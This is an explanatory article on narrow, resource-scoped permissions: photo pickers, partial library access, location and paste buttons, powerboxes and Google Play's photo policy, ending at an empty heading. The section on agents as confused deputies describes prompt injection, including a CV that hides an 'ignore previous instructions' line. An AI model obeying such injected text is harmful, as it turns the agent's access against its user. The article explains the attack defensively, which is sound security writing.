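# Permission for specific resources: photo pickers, approximate location, file and contact selection, and their use for AI agents

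## From whole capabilities to particular resources

Phones and web browsers block apps from most of a person's data until the person grants permission. For years, each permission covered a whole kind of data. An app that needed one photo got access to every photo on the phone, and an app that needed only the user's city got the user's exact position. Apple, Google and browser developers have since added narrower permissions that let people share particular photos, files or contacts, or an approximate location. The same choice now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can read files, use online accounts and act on a person's behalf. A person could give an agent access to a whole mailbox, or only to the three messages its task requires.

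### What a permission covers

An operating-system permission records that a particular app may use something the system otherwise withholds. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* lists restricted data, such as the user's contacts, and restricted actions, such as recording audio. Permissions depend on the system isolating apps from each other. Android runs each app under its own Linux user identity, according to archived documentation from Android Developers, and browsers keep websites apart in a similar way. Desktop computers traditionally did not isolate programs like this. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) points out that installing a desktop program was enough to give it unrestricted access.

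Early smartphones carried some of this over. In 2012 journalists noticed that Android apps could copy a user's photos without a permission covering photos. In a statement that appeared in 9to5Google and in Dice's *Android Apps Can Share Photos Without Permission* (2012), a Google spokesperson explained that the company had modelled photo storage on Windows and Mac OS, at a time when the pictures sat on a removable card that anyone could put into a computer. Google was then considering a permission for images. PCPD (2014), Hong Kong's privacy regulator, later showed that an app could read photos and files in an Android phone's memory without telling the user on the permission page. Android 4.4 had fixed this for shared storage, but two-thirds of Android users still ran older versions.

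Where permissions existed, they were broad. An Android developer listed them in a manifest, a file that comes with the app, and the user accepted the list on installation. The app then kept those permissions permanently. MIT Technology Review (2010) described one such app, Documents to Go, which displayed Microsoft Office files. It required permission to read and write to the phone's memory card, full internet access and access to the phone's identity. The developer said it used the phone's identity to tie product registrations to the serial number. The manifest could not specify which documents a user would later want to open.

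Part of the reason is that the list of permissions is written in advance. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) discusses a set of Unix permission flags, one of which gives the power to change the ownership of any file on the system. The set is fixed, while people create and delete files all the time, so no flag can refer to an individual file. A phone manifest has the same limit, since the developer writes it before the user has taken the photos. Asking the user later did not remove the limit. iOS prompted users the first time an app tried to use a resource, and Android adopted run-time permission requests in version 6.0 (Android Open Source Project, *Runtime permissions*), but "allow access to photos" still meant access to all photos.

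Android also had narrower permissions in those years. Its documentation describes "per-URI" permissions, which give an app access to one specific piece of data, identified by its address. A developer whose app had a broad permission had little need for these.

### The parts of a grant

Computer scientists often draw permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a user or program, each column is a resource, and each cell lists what that user or program may do with that resource. In the example that Miller and colleagues use, Alice may read the system's password file and write to a second file, but may do nothing with a third. The matrix captures who, what operation and which resource. Permissions on phones also vary in how much detail they reveal and how long they last, which makes five parts:

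- Who receives the grant. This is usually one app or one website. With photos on early Android phones, it was in effect any app on the phone.
- Which operation it allows. Suder, in *Photo library changes in iOS 14* (2020), describes an "add only" grant, under which an app can save pictures to the library without seeing what is already there. WWDC Notes' *What's new in privacy* lists a similar write-only grant for calendars.
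- Which resources it covers. An app may be able to read the whole photo library, or five photos from it.
- In what detail. A weather app may receive exact coordinates or an area. The idea is older than phones: in 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, imagined a file owner who lets others see the average of the data in a file and nothing else.
- For how long. A grant may last for one use, for a session, or until someone withdraws it.

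A platform can narrow one part of a permission and leave the others unchanged. Suder mentions two earlier changes to location access on iPhones, the "While Using" option in iOS 11 and "Allow Once" in iOS 13. Both shortened the time an app could read the location without making the location less exact. A one-time grant to a whole photo library has the same weakness, because an app can copy much of the library in one session.

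A capability-wide permission covers every resource of a kind, while a resource-scoped grant covers named items, a bounded set of items, or a reduced level of detail. Some permissions look narrower but are still capability-wide. Since Android 13, for example, apps request access to images and videos separately instead of requesting access to storage as a whole, but an app with the image permission can still read every image.

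### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The usual argument for narrower grants is the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting information listed by Saltzer and Schroeder. It holds that a program or user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An app that prints a boarding pass, for example, should be able to read that file and no others on the phone. Their main reason was that a program with less access does less damage by accident. The principle also leaves fewer programs to examine after a privilege is misused.

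Their list also includes the principle that protection should be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly. Narrower grants can make this harder because they usually require an extra decision from the user. Roesner and colleagues observed this problem in permission prompts. People who already intend to grant access find the prompt pointless and learn to dismiss the next one unread. A design that protected each photo separately by asking about each one would fail for the same reason.

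Ambient authority is access that a program can use without anyone having chosen the particular resource for it. Miller and colleagues give the example of the Unix command for opening a file, where the program supplies a file name but no credential, and the request either succeeds or fails. They compare it to a door that opens by itself for anyone who is allowed through. An app with full photo access has ambient authority over the photo library, since any line of its code can fetch any picture, whether or not the user has just tapped on it.

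Such access can do harm even when the program isn't malicious. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

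A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own access on their behalf. Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each one. If the compiler refused to write debugging output to the system directory, it would block people with a legitimate reason to put output there. If it refused only the billing file, other sensitive files would remain exposed. The operating system's rules for opening a file already needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's answer was to replace the file name with a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user with no right to the billing file would have no such token to give the compiler. (This sense of "capability" differs from the one in "capability-wide permission".) Tapping a photo in a system picker, the selection screen that an operating system or browser runs for an app, works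 in much the same way, because the tap both identifies the photo and gives the app access to it.

### Agents as deputies

A tool is a function that a language model can call, such as one that returns the text of a file or sends an email. An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out tasks by calling tools, running programs or operating a computer. For example, an agent asked to move a dental appointment would search the user's mailbox for the confirmation, check the calendar and write to the dentist.

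Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing enforcing a boundary between the two.

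David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix his compiler, but David C argues that developers may never fully fix this weakness in language models. They can make attacks harder, for instance by marking outside text as data or by training models to give priority to their instructions. His judgement about future research could be wrong, but his advice holds for as long as models remain vulnerable. He advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, since in the worst case an attacker gains whatever the agent's tools allow. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

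The breadth of a grant therefore matters more for an agent than for most apps. Excessive access makes a photo app dangerous if its developer is dishonest or careless, but it makes an agent dangerous whenever a stranger can put text in front of it. Anyone who knows the user's address can do that by sending an email. If the agent can read the whole mailbox, a successful injection could expose all of it to the attacker.

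### One profile picture out of 8,000

Suppose a person has 8,000 photos on a phone, and a new app needs one of them as a profile picture.

With full access, the app can read nearly everything in the library and, on an iPhone, write to it too, as Apple explains in its 2020 developer talk *处理有限照片图库* ("handling the limited photo library"). The task needs only one photo, but the permission also covers the other 7,999. Photo metadata often includes the location where the photo was taken, so the library also shows where its owner has been. The app may never look at any of this, but Suder complains that the user cannot tell whether it does.

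Partial library access gives an app lasting permission to read only the photos the user selects. MacRumors' *iOS 14 Privacy* (2020) reported from the test version that the iOS 14 permission prompt had gained a "Select Photos…" option alongside the options to allow access to everything or nothing. If the user selects one photo, the app can read that photo and its metadata. Apple says the app makes the same requests as before and the system filters the results to include only the selected photos. The app cannot fetch the user's albums and, according to Suder, cannot learn how many photos it is missing.

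On the first day, the app reads one photo out of 8,000. But the grant remains after the task is done, so the app can fetch that photo again next month without anyone pointing to it. Its authority is still ambient, though it covers far fewer photos. A person who wants a new profile picture must add another photo to the selection, and the old one stays readable until the person removes it. Android's version of the grant is less durable. Android Developers' *Permitir acesso parcial a fotos e vídeos* ("allow partial access to photos and videos") warns developers that access to the selected items "expires eventually".

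With a system picker, the app never holds permission for the library. The picker runs in a separate process, where the person can scroll or search through all 8,000 photos, and the app receives only the one they tap. No permission prompt appears, because tapping a photo grants access to it. Apple's speaker called the profile picture "a prime example" of a feature that needs no library access, and told developers that most apps have no reason to request it.

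All three arrangements let the app keep and upload a copy of the profile picture, but they differ in the access they give it to the other 7,999 photos.

### When the narrower grants arrived

System pickers are older than the recent wave of narrower grants. iOS already had one, but it had no search and was limited to one photo at a time. Suder's impression in 2020 was that most popular apps ignored it and asked for the whole library. A later Apple talk presents PHPicker, new in iOS 14, as its modern replacement. A post on the Android Developers Blog (2023) told developers to prepare for Selected Photos Access, Android's form of partial library access.

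The browser's upload button has long given a web page only the files that the user picks. But in 2012 Roesner and colleagues described browser support for other resources as "nascent", citing a prompt for the user's location as an example.

| Year | Release | Narrower grant | What it narrows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | iOS 14 | Partial library access | Which photos and videos | Apple |
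| 2020 | iOS 14 | PHPicker, a system picker with search and multiple selection | Which photos and videos | Apple |
| 2020 | iOS 14 | Approximate location | Level of detail | Suder |
| 2023 | Android 14 | Selected Photos Access | Which photos and videos | Android Developers Blog |
| 2023 | iOS 17 | A system photo picker that developers can embed in an app's own screen | Which photos and videos | WWDC Notes |

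## How a system picker turns a selection into permission

In the early 2000s, security researchers built desktop systems in which selecting a file gave a program permission to use it. Others later proposed extending this arrangement to cameras, location and the clipboard, and Apple and Google now use versions of it on phones. The arrangement is safe only if the app cannot alter what the user sees or fake the user's tap, so much of the engineering goes into preventing both.

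### From the tap to the photo

An iPhone app that uses PHPicker first specifies the kind of selection it wants. In Suder's sample code, the app can set the maximum number of items the user may select. The default is one, and zero means no limit. The app can also limit the picker to still images, videos or Live Photos, which are Apple's short moving pictures. It then opens the picker and waits.

If the app asked for a single photo, the picker returns it as soon as the user taps one. If the user can select several, they confirm the selection with a button. The app then receives a list with one entry per selected item. Each entry is a wrapper from which the app loads the picture, and iOS uses the same type of wrapper for drag and drop. To get any other photo, the app has to open the picker again and wait for the user to choose one.

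Android's photo picker works in the same order, except that the app receives an address for each selected item and permission to read it. A web page's file input opens the browser's own file dialog. The page then receives the file's name and contents but not its location on the computer, which browser developers treat as private. One of the browser vulnerabilities that Roesner and colleagues collected let a page learn a file's full path when the user dragged the file in.

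A picker can give an app either a copy of an item or a handle, a reference that the operating system accepts as authority to open the item. A copy is enough for a profile picture, but a word processor needs a handle or something equivalent because the user expects it to save changes to the original document. A handle can keep working long after the user selected the file, so the system needs a rule for when access expires.

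Developers lose some control over design when they use a system picker. Many apps show a sheet of recent photos when the user starts writing a post, and an app must be able to read the library to draw that sheet itself. Suder urged developers to drop the sheet and open the system picker directly.

### The powerbox

A powerbox is a trusted component that turns the user's selection of an item into permission to use that item. The term comes from CapDesk, an experimental secure desktop, according to *Re: Mandatory Access Control* (Seaborn, 2006). Seaborn built his own powerbox for Plash, a system that runs Linux programs with restricted access, and explained the reasoning in *Call-return interface for file choosers* (2005).

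Desktop programs already used a file dialog to get the name of the file a user selected. Seaborn kept the dialog and made it also grant the program the right to open that file. If the program ran the dialog itself, it could pick any file and report it as the user's choice. The dialog therefore has to run as a separate component that takes input only from the user, so that the operating system can tell the user's requests from the program's.

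Seaborn's example is a spreadsheet that someone downloads and opens in Gnumeric, a Linux spreadsheet program. Suppose the file exploits a bug to take control of Gnumeric. If Gnumeric runs with all of the user's access, the attacker can read the user's login keys and send them away. Under Plash, the attacker can only write to the spreadsheet or open a powerbox dialog and hope that the user selects the keys. Seaborn did not let programs suggest a default file, because the attacker could otherwise open the dialog with the keys already selected, and a user in a hurry might press "OK".

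Adding a powerbox to existing software was awkward. A month later, in *Announce* (2005), Seaborn released a version for Gtk, a toolkit that many Linux programs use to draw their windows. In Gtk, the file dialog was one of the program's own windows, and the program could adjust it while it was open. Seaborn's replacement ignored most of those adjustments. It worked with a simple text editor but still had problems with Gnumeric, the program in his example. The dialogs in Windows and Qt, another toolkit, suited the purpose better because a program just opened one and waited for the result. PHPicker has this simpler form.

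Researchers at Hewlett-Packard built a powerbox for Windows XP, called Polaris, without changing Windows or the applications. Polaris ran each application in its own restricted account. When the user opened a document, Polaris copied it to a folder the account could reach, then kept the two copies synchronized. A virus in the document could damage that document but not read the user's other files. It could still send the open document to someone else, because the test version did not limit network access. Polaris also had problems with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets, because the user had selected only one of the files.

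Powerboxes concentrate a lot of access in one program. CapDesk needed access to all of the user's files so that it could give out access to any of them. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) acknowledge in *The Structure of Authority* that a flaw in CapDesk is therefore as dangerous as a flaw in an ordinary desktop program. But the user depends on only one such program instead of on every program they run. A photo picker involves the same tradeoff, because it must be able to show the whole library.

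### Designation as authorization

The principle behind the powerbox is that designating an item, meaning pointing out which one you want, also authorizes its use. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro illustrate it with two Unix commands that both copy a file called `foo.txt` into one called `bar.txt`:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the `cp` command, the command interpreter passes two file names to the program, which then finds and opens the files. The user might have typed any names, so `cp` needs access to every file the user could name. In the `cat` command, the command interpreter opens the two files itself and passes `cat` a direct connection to each. `cat` could therefore work with access to only those two files, although Unix gives both programs all of the user's access.

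The two commands show that the least access a program needs depends partly on how it receives its instructions. An app needs access to the photo library if it receives a photo's name and has to look the photo up, but not if it receives the photo itself.

*Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) contrasts security by designation with security by admonition, which relies on warnings and prompts. When a program prompts for access, the user may not know why it wants it, but with designation the user starts the request and already knows the reason. Yee advises designers who are tempted to ask "Is this action acceptable?" to find out instead how the user specified the action, and to move that step into software the user trusts. For email, he proposes that selecting a person from the system's address book would give a program the right to write to that address, so that a worm could not mail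 itself to strangers.

Yee does not think designation can replace every warning. A disk search tool has to read the whole disk, and nobody would select each file for it. He suggests users could grant such access by installing the tool in a special folder. Warnings are also still needed where a user might grant something harmful by mistake, or where the system's controls are too coarse for the user to specify what they want.

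### Access control gadgets

A file dialog relies on a list of existing files, but a person who wants a map to show their location has nothing to select, and a photo does not exist until the camera takes it. In 2012, Roesner and colleagues extended the file dialog's approach to these cases with "access control gadgets", buttons that appear inside an app but belong to the operating system. A map app, for example, would leave space for a "current location" button supplied by the system. Tapping it would tell the app to show the person's location and give the app permission to access that location.

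Each kind of resource has a resource monitor, a privileged program that alone controls access to it. When an app requests a gadget, it specifies the gadget's type and position on the screen, the resource, and how long access should last. The monitor supplies the gadget and grants access when the user clicks it. A user can also grant access with certain keystrokes, gestures or voice commands, such as pressing Ctrl-V to paste.

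To stop a dishonest app from disguising the gadget, the design prevents the app from changing the gadget's pixels. The gadget must also be opaque and fully visible. The kernel, the core of the operating system, disables and greys out the gadget if anything covers even part of it. Without this rule, an app could put false labels over the copy and paste buttons.

The gadget must also stay fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds before it responds. The delay blocks an attack in which a button appears under the user's finger just before they tap something else. Roesner and colleagues assumed, as the developers of Chrome and Firefox had, that such a short delay would not bother people, but they did not test this.

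The design also ensures that the click comes from the user. The kernel passes on input from the physical mouse, keyboard or touchscreen, and no app can generate input for another. A reader who taps a location button in an advertisement inside a web page may believe that the permission goes to the page's publisher, so by default only the outermost app or page can contain working gadgets. A completely fake gadget needs no special defence because tapping it grants nothing.

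Roesner and colleagues had evidence that the system needs to draw the whole button. An earlier research system let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons and relied on a trustworthy label beside the cursor to show what each button did. When the researchers tested this approach in an online study, 61% of participants said they had not noticed the label. Attacks in which the button showed one action and the label another succeeded in 87% of trials.

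If developers cannot style the button, they may request permanent access just to keep their own design. The researchers therefore proposed letting developers choose from a fixed set of colours and sizes. This would have covered most of the access buttons they found in popular Android apps, because 73% of those buttons differed from a common form only in colour or size.

They also built a content picker that concentrates less access than CapDesk does. Each service that stores files, such as Dropbox, displays its own list of files inside the picker. When the user selects a file, the kernel transfers it from that service to the app, and the picker never gets access to it.

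### How long the access lasts

Roesner and colleagues distinguish four durations of access. One-time access covers a single act, such as taking a picture. Session access covers a continuous activity, such as recording a video, and ends when the user stops it or closes the app. Scheduled access follows conditions the user sets in advance, such as a backup every 12 hours or a monthly text message about the rent. Permanent access lasts until the user withdraws it.

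The user's actions mark the start and end of one-time and session access, so the system does not need to prompt for a duration. With one-time access, the app never uses the resource directly. For example, the camera's monitor takes the picture immediately and passes it to the app. If the app instead received the right to take one picture, it could wait until the camera was pointing at something else.

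Scheduled and permanent access are harder to limit because the app may use the resource while the user is doing something else. For scheduled access, the researchers proposed a gadget in which the user sets the time or place. For permanent access, they suggested extra confirmation and closer checks by app stores, to discourage developers from requesting it unnecessarily.

To see how often apps need each duration, the researchers examined the 50 most popular paid apps and the 50 most popular free apps on Android in November 2011. They went through each app's menus to find the features that used the resources it had requested, such as the camera, location, contacts and text messages. They found 143 uses in total:

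| What the access was for | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A direct response to a user action | 89 | 62% |
| A task that a schedule or preset condition could cover | 11 | 8% |
| A function that needed permanent access | 12 | 8% |
| Something unrelated to the app's main function, such as advertising | 11 | 8% |
| Unknown | 20 | 14% |

Of the 100 apps, 91 needed only one-time or session access for their intended functions. Scheduled access would be enough for three of the other nine. One more could display the calendar or messages through an embedded system component without reading them itself. The remaining five needed permanent access, for purposes such as intercepting outgoing calls.

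These figures support tying access to user actions, though the 5% depends on the researchers' judgement of what each app was for. It excludes advertising, which developers may have considered essential, and the researchers could not determine the purpose of one use in seven. Apps have also changed since 2011.

### Evidence on security and expectations

Roesner and colleagues also examined 631 known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox to estimate how many their design would have prevented. Most involved memory errors, failures to keep websites apart and similar problems that gadgets do not address. Another 70 involved access to the user's resources, and the researchers concluded that their design would eliminate 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. They based these counts on classifying the bugs and did not run the attacks against their prototype.

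In most of the remaining bugs, the user moved malicious content from one program into another, for example by pasting text that contained a script. Two others involved a browser's autofill. A developer writing a resource monitor could make the same mistakes, for example by letting it fill in credit card details on an unencrypted page.

The researchers surveyed users in two online studies. In the first, they asked 139 participants about the clipboard. The most common answer, given by more than 40%, was the mistaken belief that an app could read it only when the user pasted. In the second, they showed 186 participants screenshots of real Android apps and asked when each app could use a resource and when it should be able to. On average, most participants thought that an app could not use a resource before they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought that it should not be able to.

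People cared less about location than about the camera or text messages. Most believed apps could get their location without a button press, although most also thought apps should need one. Participants were also mistaken about permanent access. When they were shown an app that replied to missed calls by text message, 62% thought Android let it send messages only after a missed call, but it could send them at any time.

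Roesner and colleagues conclude that their design matches people's expectations better than the systems of the time. The surveys support this, but they measured opinions about existing apps and did not test whether people would use gadgets safely. The participants were also unrepresentative, since about four in five were men. The surveys give stronger evidence of a problem with the old permissions, which let apps do things that many users believed the system prevented.

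### Location and paste buttons

Desktop systems had already begun to use powerboxes for files when Roesner and colleagues wrote their paper, and they cite Mac OS X Lion and Windows 8 as examples. Gadgets were harder to bring to phones, because phones did not yet let one app safely display part of another inside its own screen. Roesner later developed secure embedding for Android in a system called LayerCake, described in *Security and Privacy from Untrusted Applications in Modern and Emerging Client Platforms* (2014).

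Apple later released buttons that work much like gadgets. iOS 15 introduced a location button, which gives an app the same temporary access as choosing "Allow Once" in a prompt. iOS 16 introduced a paste button, which lets an app read the clipboard when the user taps it, without a separate prompt. With the paste button, the iPhone's clipboard works more the way many of the 139 survey participants already thought clipboards worked.

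Google added a location button to Android 17 in the third test version, released in March 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026). The button gives an app the user's precise location until the user closes the app. Google's examples are finding a nearby shop and tagging a social media post, neither of which requires access to the user's location afterwards.

The button's design closely follows the compromise that Roesner and colleagues suggested. Developers can change its colours, outline, size and shape and choose a label from a fixed list, according to the Android Developers Blog, but they cannot remove or change the location icon. According to the *LocationButton* documentation for Codename One, a third-party development toolkit, Android draws the button in a separate process and the app cannot intercept taps on it.

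Android Developers' *Request session-based location access with the location button* describes an optional setting that lets an app get the user's precise location only through the button. Without this setting, an app can offer the button and still ask for broader permission elsewhere in the older way. On Android 16 and earlier, tapping the button opens the old permission prompt, so users on those versions see a similar button but don't get the new form of access.

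### What the user's selection leaves open

Roesner and colleagues aimed to control which app gets access and when. They deliberately excluded problems with the content itself. A document may contain an attack on the program that opens it, and selecting the document doesn't make it safer. They also excluded what an app does with data after getting access, such as passing a photo to another company.

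Permission also goes to the whole app. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro point out that when a user opens a spreadsheet in Excel, every component of Excel gains access to it, including the code that calculates square roots. Phone apps often contain code from other companies, such as advertising libraries. A user who picks a photo for an app cannot keep it from the advertising code inside.

People may also select something without understanding what they are granting. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge that gadgets can make it easier than prompts do to trick people in this way, because gadgets interrupt less. A dishonest developer could build a game of noughts and crosses in which the circles are location buttons, or tell players to press Ctrl-V to win. The researchers reply that people click through prompts too, and that building such a trap shows obvious malicious intent and risks legal action.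 The legal risk may deter an established company, but it offers less protection against a developer who can't be traced.

Even a genuine selection can reveal more than the user notices. A picker controls which photos an app gets, but removing details from them takes a separate step. Someone who shares a picture of a birthday cake may not think about the location in its metadata, and unless the platform removes the location first, the app may also learn the address of the party.

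## Lasting access to selected photos, and how platforms got apps to accept it

A system picker protects the photo library only if developers use it, and they can request the whole library instead. If an app does this, partial library access lets the user share only a few selected photos. Suder called Apple's improved picker the carrot and partial access the stick. Google added a similar option to Android in 2023 and later barred most apps in its store from requesting the whole library.

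### How the iPhone filters the library

iPhone apps read the photo library through PhotoKit, a programming interface from Apple. Partial access, which Apple calls the limited library, filters what PhotoKit returns. Two Apple engineers, Dickoff and Swift (2020), in *Handle the Limited Photos Library in your app*, demonstrated this with an app that could show the user's favourites. The app could still tell which photos the user had marked as favourites, but only among the selected ones.

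The filter applies to every app that uses PhotoKit, including apps released before iOS 14, which have no code for handling partial access. To keep those apps working, Apple made the old permission check return "authorized" even when the user has selected only a few photos. A newer check returns "limited", which lets developers adapt their apps.

Apps lose some functions in limited mode. Under iOS 14 they could not create or fetch albums, so developers had to redesign apps that kept pictures in their own albums. Apple partly reversed this a year later, when Jia and Swift (2021) announced in *Improve access to Photos in your app* that iOS 15 would let apps create, read and update their own albums. Any photo an app saves to the library is automatically added to its selection.

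### Changing the selection

Suppose someone selects three photos for their first post on a social media app. A week later they want to post a new photo. The app already has permission, so iOS does not show the original prompt again, and the app can display only the same three photos. The user can add the new one in three ways:

- In the phone's settings, where the user can edit the selection for each app. Suder calls this a last resort, because users have to know that the page exists and the app cannot link to it.
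- Through an automatic prompt. If the developer has not adapted the app, iOS offers to change the selection the first time the app reads the library after each launch.
- With a button inside the app that opens Apple's selection screen. Developers who add one can turn off the automatic prompt.

The automatic prompt is only a partial fix. Someone might leave the app open, take a picture with the camera and return to post it. The app has not restarted, so no prompt appears and the new picture is missing.

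Even with a button, the iOS 14 version was awkward because iOS notified the app that the selection had changed but gave it no direct way to identify the new photos. In iOS 15, the selection screen began returning the newly added photos to the app, so a journal app, for example, can now put them straight into the entry the user is writing.

Some users also thought that apps using only the system picker could see their entire library, according to Jia and Swift. Apple therefore made iOS 15 list these apps in the privacy settings, with an explanation that they receive only the photos people select. When an app requests the whole library, iOS 17 shows the user how many photos and videos full access would cover, according to MacRumors.

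### Android 14's version

On Android, the user's options depend partly on the app's target, the version of Android that its developer has prepared it for. While Google was testing Android 14, XDA Developers reported that the new "select photos" option might also appear in apps that targeted Android 13. In the final version, it appears in those apps only if the developer declares a new permission for selected photos. Android Developers gives four combinations:

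| App's target | Developer declares the new permission | User can select photos | What manages later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 13 | No | No | Not applicable |
| Android 13 | Yes | Yes | The app |
| Android 14 | No | Yes | Android |
| Android 14 | Yes | Yes | The app |

An Android app that its developer no longer updates therefore keeps its all-or-nothing request, while iPhone users could limit such apps as soon as they installed iOS 14. Apps that had full access before a phone upgraded to Android 14 also kept it until the user changed the setting.

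Google calls the third combination compatibility mode. When the user selects a few photos, Android reports the ordinary photo permission as granted but lets the app read only those photos. Android withdraws the permission once the app closes or has spent some time in the background (Rezgui, 2023, *Choosing the right storage experience*), and the user selects photos again the next time the app requests them. Partial access in this mode is closer to a one-time permission than to the iPhone's lasting one.

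A developer who declares the new permission can check whether the app has full access, partial access or none, and can decide when to let users change their selection. On Android 15, and on Android 14 phones with updated system software, the app can also request only the latest selection.

Other parts of Android's permission system can undo a user's choice. Android groups related permissions, and once a user has granted one in a group, an app update can add the others without a prompt. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) tested this on Android 16 in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*. They gave a test app permission to read images, then installed an update that also requested access to videos. Android granted the video permission without telling the user. The settings offer one switch for "Photos and videos", so the user could not revoke access to videos and keep it for images.

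Their result shows that Android's separate permissions for images and videos protect users less than the prompt suggests. They tested permission for all images, so it does not show that a selection of five photos can grow by itself. Akanji and colleagues also compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had at some point added a permission in a group they already used. That figure covers every kind of permission, and the number of apps doing this each year has fallen sharply since 2016.

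### When an app gets only part of the library

Apple and Google kept old apps running by hiding the difference between full and partial access. This can mislead both developers and users. A backup app that receives "authorized" and finds five photos could upload those five and report that the whole library is backed up.

Google similarly warns developers not to assume that a user's library is empty when an app finds no photos. The user may have switched the app from full to partial access in the settings without selecting any. Developers should offer the user a way to add photos. They should also avoid relying on a saved list of photos, because the app may no longer have access to everything on it.

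The picker and the limited library can also conflict. In *PHPickerViewController in limited library mode*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes an app that keeps an identifier for each photo and uses it to reload the photo from the library. If the user has given the app access to only some photos and then picks a different one, the app cannot load it through PhotoKit. The only workaround the developer found was to show an error and open the limited library's selection screen so that the user could pick the same photo again, which the developer called "an awful thing to do to the user".

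A respondent in the thread confirms that choosing a photo in the picker does not add it to the limited library, and recommends loading the image from the wrapper that the picker returns. The developer had already written that this failed too, and the reason is unclear from the thread.

If every picked photo joined the limited library, the app would gradually gain lasting access that the user never intended to give. Keeping the two selections separate prevents this, but it makes some apps harder to build. A journal app that relies on the picker, for example, may have to store its own copy of each picture instead of referring to the one in the library.

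### Why developers avoided Android's picker

Google introduced its photo picker with Android 13 in 2022. Since 2013, Android had offered a general file picker, which also gave apps only the files users selected. In October 2024, Android Authority's *Google Play will force many apps to use Android's Photo Picker* reported that the vast majority of apps still used the old file picker or a custom one. A custom picker needs permission to read the whole photo library. 9to5Google's *Google is pushing more Android apps to use the new photo picker* and XDA Developers also described low adoption, but none of the three gave a count.

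Developers had practical reasons to keep their own pickers. When Android Authority wrote its report, Google's picker had no search, no sorting and no quick way to select many photos. It did not show albums that other apps had created, so users had to scroll through all their photos to find those pictures. It also removed location data from every photo.

Rezgui argued that custom pickers take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that users can refuse the permission these pickers need. This argument is stronger for someone starting a new app than for a company that already has a working picker. The company would have to replace its picker with one that did less, and most of the privacy benefit would go to its users.

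Google first tried to make its picker more attractive. It made the picker available on phones going back to Android 4.4 and added pictures from Google Photos. It also opened the photo picker when an app called the old file picker to get an image. That last change required no work from app developers, but it could not affect custom pickers, which read the library directly.

### Google Play's photo and video policy

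In October 2023, Google announced a policy for its app store, Google Play. Apps that target Android 13 or later may request permission to read all images or all videos only if their core function depends on it. A developer who wants to keep either permission has to submit a declaration and pass a review.

Google gave developers more time than it first planned. Android Authority reported in October 2024 that developers had until the end of that month to submit the declaration, or until 22 January 2025 if they requested an extension. In a later version of its rules, Google moved the ordinary deadline to 22 January and the extended one to 28 May 2025. Developers who missed the January deadline without an extension could not update their apps. Since 28 May 2025, Google has been able to remove any app that does not comply.

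That version defined core functionality as an app's main purpose, without which the app would not work. The app also had to need photos persistently or frequently. Uploading a profile picture, choosing a playlist image and photographing a cheque for a bank did not qualify. Developers of social, messaging and photo-editing apps could apply if they could show a need for broad access. Having a custom picker did not justify broad access, because such an app needs only the photos that users select.

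Google's current rules, in *Understanding Restricted Permissions with minimum scope alternatives*, put more weight on whether a system picker can do the job. Gallery apps remain the main example of apps that need broad access. Other apps may qualify if the picker is technically insufficient for their core function, but Google no longer names social and messaging apps as examples. Developers with custom pickers do not qualify automatically, but they can submit a declaration explaining what the system picker lacks. Each feature Google adds to the picker therefore weakens the case for broad access.

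Google exempts private apps and enterprise device management apps. It also lets developers use a system picker other than its own. Developers who pass the review still have to make a reasonable effort to serve people who refuse broad access, for example by offering them a picker.

Google's *AEP guideline* sets stricter requirements for apps to qualify for a Google programme called AEP. The app must open Android's standard or embedded photo picker at the main point where users choose photos or videos. An app that only requests photo permissions, or only handles partial access, does not qualify, even if it supports selected photos exactly as Google recommended in 2023. Apps can stay in the store without meeting this requirement, but it shows that Google prefers the picker to partial access.

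The guideline exempts apps whose core use involves bulk operations on photos, if the developer provides evidence, and apps that use only pictures from their own private storage. Developers can also ask Google to accept an equivalent picker.

### Apps that need the whole library

Dickoff and Swift said that apps for browsing, editing, taking and backing up photos need full access. The need is clearest for backup apps, which are meant to copy every new photo. With partial access, the user would have to select each photo after taking it, and any they forgot would not be backed up. Apps that replace the phone's gallery have the same problem.

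Camera apps have a weaker case. Permission to add photos is enough for saving pictures, and under partial access on an iPhone they can read the pictures they have saved, because iOS adds those to the selection automatically. They need more access only if they also show photos from elsewhere.

Editing apps also differ in how much access they need. An editor that opens one picture at a time can use the picker, and Simons (2026) reports in *This fan-favorite image editor is the first app* that Snapseed does. An editor that searches the library for duplicates would need much broader access. Google also seems to have stopped treating editing as a reason for broad access. Its earlier rules listed editing alongside managing and maintaining galleries, while the current ones list only managing and maintaining.

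### Google's response to complaints

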